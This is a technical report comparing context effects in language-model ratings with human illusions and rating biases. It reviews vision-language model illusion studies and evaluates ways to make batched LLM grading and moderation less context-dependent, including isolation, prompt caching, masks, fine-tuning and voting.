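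We can check that the two grey squares are the same shade by covering the picture with a card that has a hole over each square. The card is still a background, but it is the same one for both squares. Similarly, we can give two essays the same context by judging each alone in a fresh prompt with the same instruction.

### What a text model lacks

A light meter can measure the grey square, so we can say that a person who sees two different greys is wrong. We have no such measurement for an essay's quality, or for the ratings models gave to sums of money alone and together. The amounts were exact, but the models were asked how winning them would feel.

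The eye also loses information early, because its nerve cells have a limited range of responses and use much of it for differences between neighbouring areas. A language model, by contrast, receives the essay it is judging as the same tokens in every prompt, and the whole text stays available while it writes the rating.

A text model has no receptive field. A retinal cell always compares the same small centre with the same surrounding ring, while a model's attention weights depend on the text. In most language models, later items also can't change how the model processed earlier ones, whereas a white background surrounds the grey square on all sides at once.

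Finally, eyes adapt to the level of light. After a few minutes in a dark room, we see things that were invisible at first, and this wears off in daylight. A model's weights, however, normally stay the same from one prompt to the next, and earlier items affect the model only while their text is in the prompt.

A model's ratings could still show contrast. Range-frequency theory, for example, describes how people use a rating scale and doesn't depend on the eye. But a retinal explanation of simultaneous contrast can't explain why a text model marks an essay down.

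### Seeing or remembering?

A *vision-language model* accepts pictures as well as text. Yang and colleagues explain that such models cut a picture into patches and use attention to relate every patch to all the others. The models therefore receive a visual signal, but they process it very differently from a retina.

Because classic illusions are famous, they are a poor test of these models. In the Ebbinghaus illusion, two equal circles look unequal because large circles surround one and small circles surround the other. The surrounding circles are the *inducers*, the parts of the picture that mislead people. A model that calls the two circles equal may have compared them, or may have recognised the figure and recalled the usual explanation.

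Changing the circles' true sizes helps to separate these possibilities. The table shows the answers each would produce when the question is whether the circles are really the same size.

| How the model answers | Equal circles with inducers | Unequal circles with inducers | Unequal circles without inducers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compares the circles accurately | same | different | different |
| Is misled by the inducers, as people are | different | usually different | different |
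| Recalls the famous figure | same | same | different |
| Tends to say "same" | same | same | same |

The second row says "usually" because a real difference in the opposite direction can cancel the illusion.

Tomer Ullman ran an early version of this test in *The Illusion-Illusion* (2024), showing models pictures that resemble well-known illusions but contain no illusion. The models often treated them as real illusions. In *Do Large Vision-Language Models Distinguish between the Actual and Apparent Features* (2025), Shinozaki, Doi and colleagues credit Ullman with the first systematic study of such pictures. They also note that it included no human participants and that Ullman alone interpreted the models' open-ended answers.

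Shinozaki and colleagues added 52 human participants and fixed answer options. They drew genuine and fake versions of 14 illusions. In the fake Ebbinghaus figure, for example, the circle that looks larger really is larger. They asked separately how each figure appears and how it really is. GPT-4o answered both questions correctly for 21 of 28 pictures of genuine illusions, and Claude 3.5 for 17. On the fake versions of those same pictures, GPT-4o got both right for 3 of 21 and Claude for none of 17. For most of the fakes, the models described the appearance correctly but said that the two parts were really equal. The most common human answer was correct for every fake picture in the human test.

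The evidence for recall is stronger for GPT-4o than for Claude. Without the inducers, GPT-4o got both answers right for 11 of the 21 pictures, so the inducers account for much of its failure. Claude got both right for only 2 of 17. It often called clearly different shapes equal even when nothing surrounded them, which fits the last row of the table better than the third.

### VI-Probe

The largest experiment of this kind is VI-Probe, from *Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026). It covers 27 classic illusions of size, brightness, colour and orientation. Sun and colleagues varied the true sizes, shades or angles in ten steps and made a matching control without inducers for every picture. They asked each question in two opposite forms, such as whether the targets are the same and whether they are different. A model scored only if it got both right, so random answers would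 score 25%.

The table shows the percentage of correct pairs. The last column is the drop from original to changed pictures when inducers are present, divided by the same drop when they are absent. For GPT-5, this is 87.3 / 44.3 = 1.97.

| Model | Original, inducers | Changed, inducers | Original, no inducers | Changed, no inducers | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 92 | 4 | 97 | 52 | 1.97 |
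| GPT-5-Mini | 87 | 9 | 93 | 30 | 1.24 |
| GPT-5-Nano | 46 | 47 | 56 | 66 | 0.12 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 68 | 28 | 89 | 49 | 1.01 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 71 | 26 | 89 | 45 | 1.01 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 46 | 51 | 84 | 62 | 0.23 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 76 | 21 | 92 | 50 | 1.30 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 52 | 42 | 82 | 47 | 0.28 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 71 | 23 | 89 | 30 | 0.81 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 78 | 16 | 89 | 24 | 0.96 |
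| Qwen3-VL-8B | 63 | 33 | 94 | 29 | 0.47 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 65 | 18 | 92 | 24 | 0.70 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 61 | 24 | 88 | 19 | 0.54 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 55 | 18 | 84 | 21 | 0.59 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 22 | 14 | 74 | 11 | 0.13 |

GPT-5 is the clearest case of recall. It answered correctly for about half of the changed pictures without inducers but almost none with them. If the inducers had misled it as they mislead people, it should also have failed on the originals, where it scored 92%. But recall doesn't explain all of its errors, because it also missed about half of the changes when there was no famous figure to recognise.

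Sun and colleagues interpret a ratio well above 1 as memory overriding sight, a ratio near 1 as competition between the two, and a lower ratio as weak vision. This interpretation is unreliable because models can have low ratios for different reasons. Claude Haiku 4.5 did about equally well on original and changed illusions, while Qwen2.5-VL-3B did badly on both.

The drop in accuracy on the original pictures may be more informative. Recalling the famous figure should help there, since the remembered answer is correct. Yet the inducers lowered accuracy by 21 percentage points for Claude Opus 4.1 and 38 for Haiku 4.5, against 5 for GPT-5. We would expect such drops if the inducers misled the models, though a more crowded picture might also have caused them.

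The results on the strength of the change are hard to use. According to the paper, GPT-5's accuracy without inducers fell from 70% to 25% as the change grew stronger, although a larger difference should be easier to see. With inducers, its accuracy stayed between 0% and 5%. The paper also describes the gap between the two as constant at about 62 points, so these figures can't all be right. Sun and colleagues report that most models failed on changes too small for people to detect reliably, but they collected human judgments for only some of the pictures.

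Sun and colleagues also told the models to ignore prior knowledge and compare carefully. On size illusions, this raised GPT-5's score on changed pictures by 64 points and lowered its score on originals by 84. They take the gain as a sign that GPT-5 can see the changes when it doesn't rely on memory. However, a model that switched from always saying "same" to always saying "different" would show the same pattern. The instruction may also have changed the question. One version told the models to judge only by what is visible, and a person following it would say the circles in the original picture look different.

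### How it is and how it looks

*Classical visual illusions in vision-language models under an instruction ladder* (Watanabe, 2026) separates these two questions using 300 new drawings of 25 illusions. Some drawings showed the illusion, some had the inducers reversed so that, where possible, they favoured the other side, and some had no inducers. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5 answered eight versions of each question, with and without extended reasoning, giving 460,800 answers in total.

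When Watanabe asked which line *is* longer, or the equivalent, Haiku gave the illusory answer in 13% of cases without reasoning and 3% with reasoning, and Sonnet gave it in less than 1%. When asked which line *looks* longer, the models gave the illusory answer more often. They did so in 71–89% of cases even after a prompt had stated that the lines were equal.

People also keep seeing an illusion after they learn the truth. But the wording "Even so, which line looks longer?" encourages the model to pick a side, so Watanabe also looked only at the answers that named a side and counted how many chose the one favoured by the illusion. A fixed preference for "left" or "top" would give 50%, because the reversed pictures move the illusion to the other side. After the prompt had stated the truth, the average was 85% for Sonnet with reasoning and 55%, close to chance, for Haiku without reasoning.

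The grey patch was among the clearest cases. Sonnet's side answers always followed the backgrounds, before and after it was told that the patches were equal. Haiku's followed them 94–100% of the time before and 79–97% after. Without differing backgrounds, the models almost always called equal patches equal, and they detected a real 10% difference 96% of the time.

This shows that the answers depend on the picture, but not that the patch looks lighter to the model in the sense that it would to a person. A model that has read that grey looks lighter on black can simply name the side with the black background, and it will still give the expected answer when the backgrounds are swapped. Watanabe acknowledges that the data can't distinguish between these explanations.

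Some answers clearly came from recognition. Watanabe took two patterns famous for apparent movement, the Pinna–Brelstaff rings and the Ouchi pattern, and removed the features that cause the effect. Both models still said the patterns moved or shimmered in 94–100% of cases. They also reported a triangle in a version of the Kanizsa figure whose notched discs face outwards and form no triangle.

The study also lacks the condition that revealed GPT-5's errors in VI-Probe, a real difference in a picture with inducers. Its 10% differences appeared only in pictures without inducers. Wherever a line or patch had inducers, the correct factual answer was "same", which is also the answer a model would give from memory. Sonnet's near-perfect factual answers could therefore come from memory. Adding a 10% difference to a picture with inducers would test this.

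A competition entry by Zha, Wang and colleagues (2026), *Illusion-Aware Visual Preprocessing and Anti-Illusion Prompting for Classic Illusion Understanding*, applies the idea of the card with two holes. It used software to weaken or remove the inducers before the picture went to Claude Opus 4.6. For small squares in simultaneous contrast, the software cut out both squares and placed them side by side on neutral grey. For circles, it laid a mirror image of one over the other so that any difference in size appeared as a ring. The full system was right on 99% of original and 82% of changed pictures, for an official score of 90.5%.

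An earlier version with reference lines and highlighted targets had scored 73.1%. The final step added both new prompts and a majority vote over five answers, so we can't tell how much each contributed. The result is also weak evidence about the model's own vision, because the software had already done part of the comparison.

### People show both directions

Human judgments don't follow a single pattern that a model's ratings could be compared with. Laboratory studies summarised in *Decision contamination in the wild* (Vinson, Dale and Jones, 2019) found that when people estimate the length of a line or the loudness of a tone, their estimates shift towards the previous one. But when they sort the same lines or tones into categories such as small, medium and large, their answers shift away from the previous one.

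Moral ratings can show contrast too. In a 1968 example by Parducci, people judged poisoning a neighbour's barking dog more evil after they had rated stealing a hotel towel than after they had rated using guns on striking workers.

Vinson and colleagues looked for the same effect in 2.2 million Yelp reviews and more than four million Amazon ratings of films and television. On Yelp, for each additional star in a person's previous review, the next rating was about 0.16 stars lower, relative to that person's average. For the review seven places back, the difference was below 0.03 stars. The previous rating explained about 2% of the variance on Yelp and 1.5% on Amazon.

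Some of this contrast may come from the way they measured it. They subtracted the average of a reviewer's other ratings from the current one, and that average includes the previous rating. Suppose a reviewer has written only two reviews and gives 3 or 5 stars at random. The average subtracted from the second rating is then the first rating. After a 5, the second rating is on average one star below it, and after a 3 it is one star above. This looks like contrast, although the first review had no influence on the second. Yelp's reviewers had written an average of about four reviews, so the problem could be large. It would also shrink when the reviews compared are further apart in a reviewer's history, because people with few reviews are then excluded.

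Vinson and colleagues checked their result by shuffling each person's reviews, and the effect disappeared. But if the shuffle sometimes paired a review with itself, those pairs would bias the result in the opposite direction and could hide the problem. The laboratory studies are therefore better evidence than the online reviews that people show contrast.

Eco-labels produced the opposite result. Skog, Marsh and Sörqvist (2026), in *Carbon footprint judgments in context*, asked people to rate the combined carbon footprint of houses inside a frame from 1 to 9, based only on those houses. Green labels marked environmentally certified houses and yellow labels marked conventional ones. Both experiments that varied the labels outside the frame, with 59 people each, found assimilation, with higher ratings when the surrounding houses were yellow than when they were green.

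Skog and colleagues explain the effect by averaging. People seemed to average the houses inside the frame even when asked for a total. In the first experiment, they gave 18 yellow houses a mean rating of 7.56 but gave 18 yellow and 18 green houses together only 5.63, although adding houses can't reduce the total.

According to an older theory by Schwarz and Bless, people assimilate an item to its context if they mentally group the two. If they keep them separate, the context becomes a standard for comparison and produces contrast. Consistent with this, assimilation was stronger when Skog and colleagues said that all the houses shared a power source. However, separate power sources only weakened assimilation and didn't produce contrast. The prompts had also said that the outside houses were in the same town, which gave people a reason to consider them, so Skog and colleagues don't claim to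 have found a purely perceptual effect.

People show both contrast, as with the poisoned dog, and assimilation, as with the houses, so a model whose judgments shift in the same direction as people's is only weak evidence of a shared mechanism. The evidence would be stronger if the model's effect changed direction under the same conditions as people's, for instance if its estimates shifted towards the previous item while its category judgments shifted away from it.

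### Shaming and shaving an elder

People and models can also agree on familiar cases for different reasons. In *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025) took 30 short moral cases that models and people had rated nearly the same. They changed a few words in each, sometimes only one letter, so that the meaning changed but the text stayed similar. Then 374 people rated either the original or the reworded cases from −4 (extremely unethical) to +4 (extremely ethical).

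| Original | Change | People | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut off an elder's beard to shame him | "shame" → "shave" | −2.94 → 0.48 | −3.90 → −3.82 |
| Campaign to release wrongfully convicted prisoners | "wrongfully" → "rightfully" | 2.60 → −1.35 | 3.86 → 3.81 |
| Set traps to kill stray cats | "stray cats" → "rats" | −2.78 → 1.24 | −3.96 → −1.59 |

On average, the rewording changed people's ratings by 2.20 points, GPT-4o-mini's by 0.42, Llama-3.1-70B's by 1.18, and Centaur's by 1.25. The paper calls GPT-4o-mini "GPT-4". Centaur is a version of Llama-3.1-70B trained on data from psychological experiments.

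In most of this report, a small shift in a rating is a good sign because the item hasn't changed. Here the item has changed, so a rating that stays the same means the model missed the difference. A test of stability alone would have scored GPT-4o-mini well for this mistake. The models are old and some cases are bizarre, such as closing an elevator door on an elderly mosquito, so the numbers may not apply to current models. But they show why agreement with people on well-known cases doesn't establish that a model will react as people do when a case changes.

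### Which parts of the analogy hold?

The best-supported similarity is that people and models both judge items relative to one another. The surrounding items change how people rate moral acts and how models rate search passages. But this similarity is very general, because any judge, human or not, that has to place items on a scale with vague boundaries has a reason to compare them.

Context also has more influence on uncertain judgments. Models changed their verdicts more often on items they judged with low confidence, and Yang and colleagues say that human vision relies heavily on prior knowledge and expectations when a picture is ambiguous. But any small influence can change a verdict near the threshold, so we can learn little from this similarity about what causes the change.

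The analogy fails where it depends on the eye, because the retina can't explain an effect in text. The picture experiments also show that a model can give the same answer as a person, or the physically correct one, without comparing the shapes. The analogy also fails for variation between judges, so running one model 60 times isn't like asking 60 people. On the original moral cases, the standard deviation was between 1 and 2.4 points across people, but usually below 0.3 across ten runs of GPT-4o-mini.

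Most of the text experiments in this report did not test the comparison. AMEL, Temkit's study of earlier verdicts, had no human participants, and neither did the experiment with search passages. Nobody seems to have checked whether the direction of a model's context effect depends on the same conditions as it does in people.

### What a matched experiment would need

Suppose people and a model rate the same new essays on the same scale with the same instruction. A middling essay appears in three conditions: alone, among strong essays and among weak ones. Each person should see only one condition, because people would remember the essay, while a model starts afresh with every prompt. The essays in each condition should be on one page, because people who read them one after another would forget details of the earlier ones, while the model would still have the full text.

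Raw shifts in the ratings wouldn't be comparable, because one judge may use more of the scale than the other. Vision scientists avoid a similar problem by adjusting one patch until it looks the same as the other, which expresses the illusion as a physical difference. The essay experiment could use essays of known quality to express the context effect as a difference in grade. Suppose strong neighbours lower the model's rating by 0.6 points and people's by 0.3. If, when essays are judged alone, a one-grade improvement raises the model's rating by 1.2 points and people's by 0.6, the context effect equals half a grade for both.

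The experiment should also try to change the direction of the effect. Half the judges could be told that the neighbouring essays come from the same class, and half that they come from another school. If Schwarz and Bless are right about people, the first group should show more assimilation or less contrast. A model that shows this pattern would resemble people in a more specific way than one that only gives an essay a lower mark when it appears among better ones.

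Detecting such differences takes many people. If individual ratings have a standard deviation of 1.5 points and each person rates one target essay, a study needs about 220 people in each of the two conditions to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.4 points.

For pictures, the experiment should combine the conditions that earlier studies tested separately. It would show people and models equal and unequal patches, with and without inducers, and ask both whether the patches are equal and whether they look equal. The most convincing test would use a new illusion that misleads people but resembles no published figure, so that a model cannot recall a published explanation.

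## What makes judgments less dependent on context?

Putting one item in each prompt completely removes the influence of other items. For example, if a model grades each student's answer in a separate prompt, the grade can't depend on classmates' answers. Temkit calls a fresh context for every item the simplest fix, and Xie and Alanwar recommend it for ambiguous items. Judgments are still noisy and sensitive to wording, and the model's verdict on an isolated item is not necessarily its real one.

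### What isolation costs

Suppose an instruction has 500 tokens and each item has 60. Judging an item alone uses 560 input tokens. In a batch of 25, the instruction appears only once, which adds 20 tokens per item, so each item uses 80. Judging items separately therefore uses seven times as many input tokens.

Prompt caching closes most of this gap. When a model reads a prompt, it computes numbers for every token that later tokens draw on. In most language models, these numbers don't depend on what comes later, so the numbers for the instruction are the same whatever item follows it. The provider can store them and charge less for reusing them, and nothing from one item reaches the next. Xie and Alanwar express the cost per item as follows, where S is the length of the instruction, L the length of an item, k the batch size and c the price of cached text as a fraction of the normal price:

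alone, with a cached instruction: c × S + L

in a batch, without caching: S / k + L

Isolation is the cheaper of the two when c is below 1/k. The table gives the cost per item in normally priced input tokens.

| Set-up | Tokens per item |
|---|---|
| Alone, no caching | 560 |
| Alone, instruction cached at 1/10 of the price | 110 |
| Alone, cached at 1/20 | 85 |
| Alone, cached at 1/40 | 72.5 |
| Batch of 25, no caching | 80 |
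| Batch of 25, cached at 1/10 | 62 |

OpenAI charges a tenth of the normal price for cached text on most models from GPT-5.6 onwards, and a twentieth on four of the newest. According to Anthropic's developer guide *Prompt caching*, its standard rate is also a tenth, but it charges a twentieth for Claude Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 and a fortieth for Claude Fable 5.1. At both companies' default settings, storing the text costs 1.25 times the normal price, which adds little to the total over thousands of items.

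However, neither company would cache this instruction as it stands, because it is too short. The minimum is 1,024 tokens on OpenAI's models from GPT-5.6 onwards and between 512 and 4,096 on Anthropic's, depending on the model. Both companies suggest lengthening an instruction that falls short. Adding 12 tokens is enough for Opus 5.5, which charges $4 per million input tokens. The input for grading 100,000 items would then cost about $34 with each item alone and the instruction cached, compared with $32 in uncached batches and $224 with each item alone and no caching. With OpenAI's higher minimum, and cached tokens billed at a tenth of the normal rate, each item would be billed as the equivalent of 162 full-price tokens, and lengthening the instruction would save money from the third request onwards.

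The extra text should be useful, such as worked examples for each grade. Like any rewording, it may change verdicts, so the operator has to check the new prompt before relying on it.

Caching can cost more than not caching if it is set up carelessly. The shared text has to come before the item, whereas Xie and Alanwar's prompts put the question last. With Anthropic's automatic setting, the stored section ends with the item, which changes every time, so each request stores a new section and reuses none, at a cost of about 700 tokens per item. To avoid this, the developer has to mark the end of the instruction as the end of the stored section. Requests sent at the same moment also miss the cache, because the stored text only becomes available once the first response has started.

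### Masks that hide the neighbours

An attention mask stops a model from using some parts of a text when it processes others. If the mask limits each item to the instruction and the item itself, one prompt can contain 25 student answers without any of them affecting how the model processes the others.

This isn't enough to make the verdicts separable. Xie and Alanwar point out that the verdict needs the same restriction as the item. In some designs, the text the model writes after reading the items still draws on all of them, so an item's neighbours can affect its grade. Such a design can make the order of the items irrelevant, but the grades still depend on which items are included.

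The item's slot must also not affect the judgment. Models number the positions in a text, so in the example above, the first item occupies positions 501 to 560 and the twelfth occupies 1,161 to 1,220. To remove the slot's effect, the software would have to number every item from 501 and give every item the same label.

If all these conditions hold, the model does the same calculation for each item as it would in a separate prompt, apart from rounding. The mask is then a way to run isolated grading with little compute, and it has the same limits. Using it also requires control over the software that runs the model. Xie and Alanwar recommend such masks but don't report a test of their own.

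A mask also removes helpful comparisons. Frohmann, Alavi and colleagues (2026), in *Equal Ranking Quality, Different Decisions*, had a trained model look for passages that support the answer to a question. Its ranking quality, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.043 higher when it scored ten passages together than one at a time, perhaps because the answers depended on several passages. They found no clear difference on ordinary search relevance.

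### Training a model to ignore the order

The main contribution of Frohmann and colleagues is a training method called order-consistency fine-tuning. The model scores the same passages in two random orders, and the training reduces the following error, averaged over the passages:

error = (score in the first order − target)² + λ × variance of the scores across the orders

The target is normally the score the same model gave before training, and λ sets the weight given to consistency. If a passage scores 0.6 in one order and 0.8 in the other, the mean is 0.7 and the variance is 0.01. Without the first term, the model could reduce the variance to zero by giving every passage the same score.

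Three tasks were used to measure how often reordering changed the result of the next step. In the first, a threshold determines which passages are kept, and the overlap is the number kept under both orders divided by the number kept under at least one. In the second, another model answers a question from the five best passages. In the third, the scores are used to choose a preferred and a rejected response for training another model. The results are for Qwen3-4B.

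| Version | Overlap of kept passages | Answer changes | Chosen pair changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.44 | 22.1% | 87.7% |
| Untrained, scores averaged over ten orders | 0.71 | 15.7% | 63.6% |
| Fine-tuned on one order | 0.66 | 17.7% | 86.9% |
| Fine-tuned on shuffled orders, no consistency term | 0.76 | 16.2% | 70.7% |
| Order-consistency fine-tuning | 0.84 | 12.5% | 66.1% |

An overlap of 0.84 means that two sets of ten passages would share about nine, while 0.44 means they would share about six. Slightly more than half of this improvement came from ordinary fine-tuning on one order, about a quarter from shuffling the orders, and only about a fifth from the consistency term. On two of the three tasks, the trained model's ranking from a single order was more stable than the untrained model's average over ten orders. For all 12 trained models, which had 1.7 to 32 billion parameters,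 this training also produced more stable rankings than training on targets averaged over ten orders.

In the third task, reordering the responses still changes the chosen pair two times out of three. GPT-5.4 did better without special training, changing the pair 48.9% of the time. But it gave equal scores to nearly half of the pairs it rated, and the 48.9% figure assumes a tie-break that ignores the order. When tied responses stayed in the order of the prompt, the figure rose to 85.1%.

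The consistency term targets only the effect of order and slot. Some of the benefit remained when the researchers replaced some of the candidates. Instability was 0.031, compared with 0.099 after fine-tuning on one order, where 0 means no change in the ranking. But the term compares batched scores only with one another, so it doesn't pull them towards the score an item would get alone. The method also needs a model whose weights the operator can change. The researchers tested it on search results and responses, not on essays or abusive comments.

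### Voting over several orders

Voting works with any model. The operator submits each batch several times in different orders and takes the majority verdict for each item.

Xie and Alanwar tested majority voting with their five smaller models on harm and grading, using two random divisions of the items into batches. Voting over three orders left 71–76% of the flips between the two divisions, five orders left 60–69%, and nine left 52–60%. For Granite-3.3-8B on grading, nine orders reduced the flip rate from 21.9% to 12.4%.

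The result is weak partly because reordering never changes which items share the prompt, so it can't remove the effect of membership described earlier. Suppose a model judges an answer correct in 80% of the orders of one batch and 20% of the orders of another. Single verdicts from the two batches differ 68% of the time, but majority verdicts over nine orders differ 96% of the time, because voting makes each batch's verdict more consistent and the two batches favour different verdicts.

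The other reason is that close decisions need many orders before the majority verdict becomes stable. Suppose an answer gets "correct" in 60% of orders, whichever other items are in the batch. Two single verdicts differ 48% of the time, and two majority verdicts, each over nine orders, still differ 39% of the time. For an answer that gets "correct" in 90% of orders, the same vote reduces disagreement from 18% to 0.2%, so voting mainly helps items that were already fairly stable.

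The slow settling of judgments across orders matters more than which items share the batch. According to Xie and Alanwar's threshold model, nine orders would leave 42–45% of the flips even if batch membership had no effect. Averaging the language model's probabilities instead of counting votes didn't clearly help, since nine orders still left 49–60% of the flips. With unlimited orders, the threshold model predicts that two batches would still disagree on 4.5–8.9% of items.

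Taking a majority vote over several orders of a batch also brings verdicts only slightly closer to those from grading each item alone. Verdicts from a single order differed from the isolated verdicts on 11.2–19.7% of items, and majority verdicts from nine orders differed on 9.1–18.6%. Voting over entirely new batches averages out the effect of which other items are in the batch as well as their order, but most of the disagreement remained even with fifteen batches.

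At 80 tokens per item and order, grading in three orders uses 240 tokens per item and grading in nine uses 720. Grading each item alone without caching uses 560, so nine orders seem better only if the batch itself improves the judgments.

### Corrections and prompts

A correction based on token probabilities takes less computation because it adjusts scores the model has already produced. One example is the division by the probabilities for an empty item, described earlier. Frohmann and colleagues tested a related method called CapCal, which doesn't take the candidates' content into account. They found no measurable gain in ranking quality (0.370 before, 0.372 after) or in the overlap of kept passages (0.439 before, 0.427 after).

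An adjustment like this can remove only a bias that many items share. If a batch raises one student's score and lowers another's, shifting both scores by the same amount can't restore both. Xie and Alanwar's results for a closed moderation model show the same limit. When they moved the threshold so that the model flagged as many comments in batches as alone, the share of changed decisions went from 6.5% to 6.6% on one test set and from 8.9% to 8.6% on the other. For some open models, though, such a shift accounted for about half of the disagreement on harm. For long conversations, Temkit suggests a different correction, based on probabilities, but doesn't test it.

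Balanced batches have a similar weakness. Search systems often put the most promising passages in the first prompt and the least promising in the last. When Frohmann and colleagues spread both kinds evenly across prompts, ranking quality rose from 0.370 to 0.422, probably because grades from different prompts became more comparable. The overlap barely changed, from 0.439 to 0.443.

The evidence for prompts that ask a model to judge differently is even weaker. The grading prompt in the opening example already told the model to grade each answer on its own. The follow-up on threshold priming by Chen and colleagues tested ten personalities: high and low versions of five traits, such as openness and agreeableness. A model described how a person with each personality makes judgments, and the researchers added that description to the prompt.

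Compared with no personality, high agreeableness narrowed the gap between ratings after poor and after good passages in all eight set-ups on each Llama 3 model, but in none on GPT-3.5. Low neuroticism was the most consistent across models, narrowing the gap in six of the eight set-ups on each. The published counts for all ten personalities add up to 60 improvements out of 80 for the 8-billion-parameter Llama, 49 for the larger one and 27 for GPT-3.5. If almost any personality helps one model and most hurt another, the traits may not be what matters. A neutral text of the same length would test this, but the experiment didn't include one.

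Chen and colleagues also did not check whether the ratings remained accurate. This matters because a model that gave every passage the same rating would have no gap, but its ratings would be useless.

### If items have to share a prompt

An operator may still have to batch, for example because the provider doesn't cache short instructions. The first step is to measure agreement with isolated grading. Suppose a moderator draws 1,000 comments and has the model judge each alone, in two random divisions into batches of 25, and once more in the first division with new item labels. With the token counts above, this takes 800,000 input tokens, or $3.20 at $4 per million. Possible results are:

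| Comparison | Decisions that differ |
|---|---|
| Same batches, new labels | 4% |
| First and second division | 13% |
| First division and alone | 15% |

The last figure has a margin of error of at least two percentage points. If it were only slightly above the 4% for new labels, as it might be for an easy task like star ratings, the moderator could reasonably keep batching. At 15%, it makes sense to find the ambiguous comments and judge those alone.

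A comment is usually considered ambiguous if its isolated probability of "flag" is between 0.1 and 0.9, but computing that for every comment requires judging every comment alone. The moderator therefore needs a measure available from the batch, such as the batched probability of "flag", and can use the sample to check how well it works. Suppose 250 of the 1,000 comments have a batched probability between 0.1 and 0.9, and they include 90 of the 150 changed decisions. Judging those 250 alone leaves 60 decisions that differ from isolated grading, or 6%.

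The mixture uses 80 + 0.25 × 560 = 220 tokens per comment, compared with 560 for judging every comment alone. If isolated prompts could be cached at a tenth of the price, the figures would be equivalent to 108 and 110 full-price tokens, and there would be almost no reason to prefer the mixture.

Without access to probabilities, the moderator could batch all the comments twice, then individually judge only those that received two different verdicts. This would miss comments that receive the same verdict in both batches but a different one when judged alone. In Xie and Alanwar's data on harm and grading, the decisions in all three random batches differed from the isolated decision for 3.5–10.2% of items.

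Judging some comments alone and others in batches can also be unfair. With a model like Gemma-4-E4B, which flagged far more comments when it judged them alone than in batches, a comment judged alone would face a stricter standard. The moderator can use the sample to choose thresholds that flag the same share of comments under both methods, then check again how many decisions differ.

The published result should give the flip rates beside the accuracy. In this example, the moderator would report the accuracy for items graded alone and in batches, the 15% and 13% of decisions that changed with the context, the 4% that changed with the labels, and the 6% that still differ from isolated grading after the second step. Of these figures, only the accuracy requires human labels.
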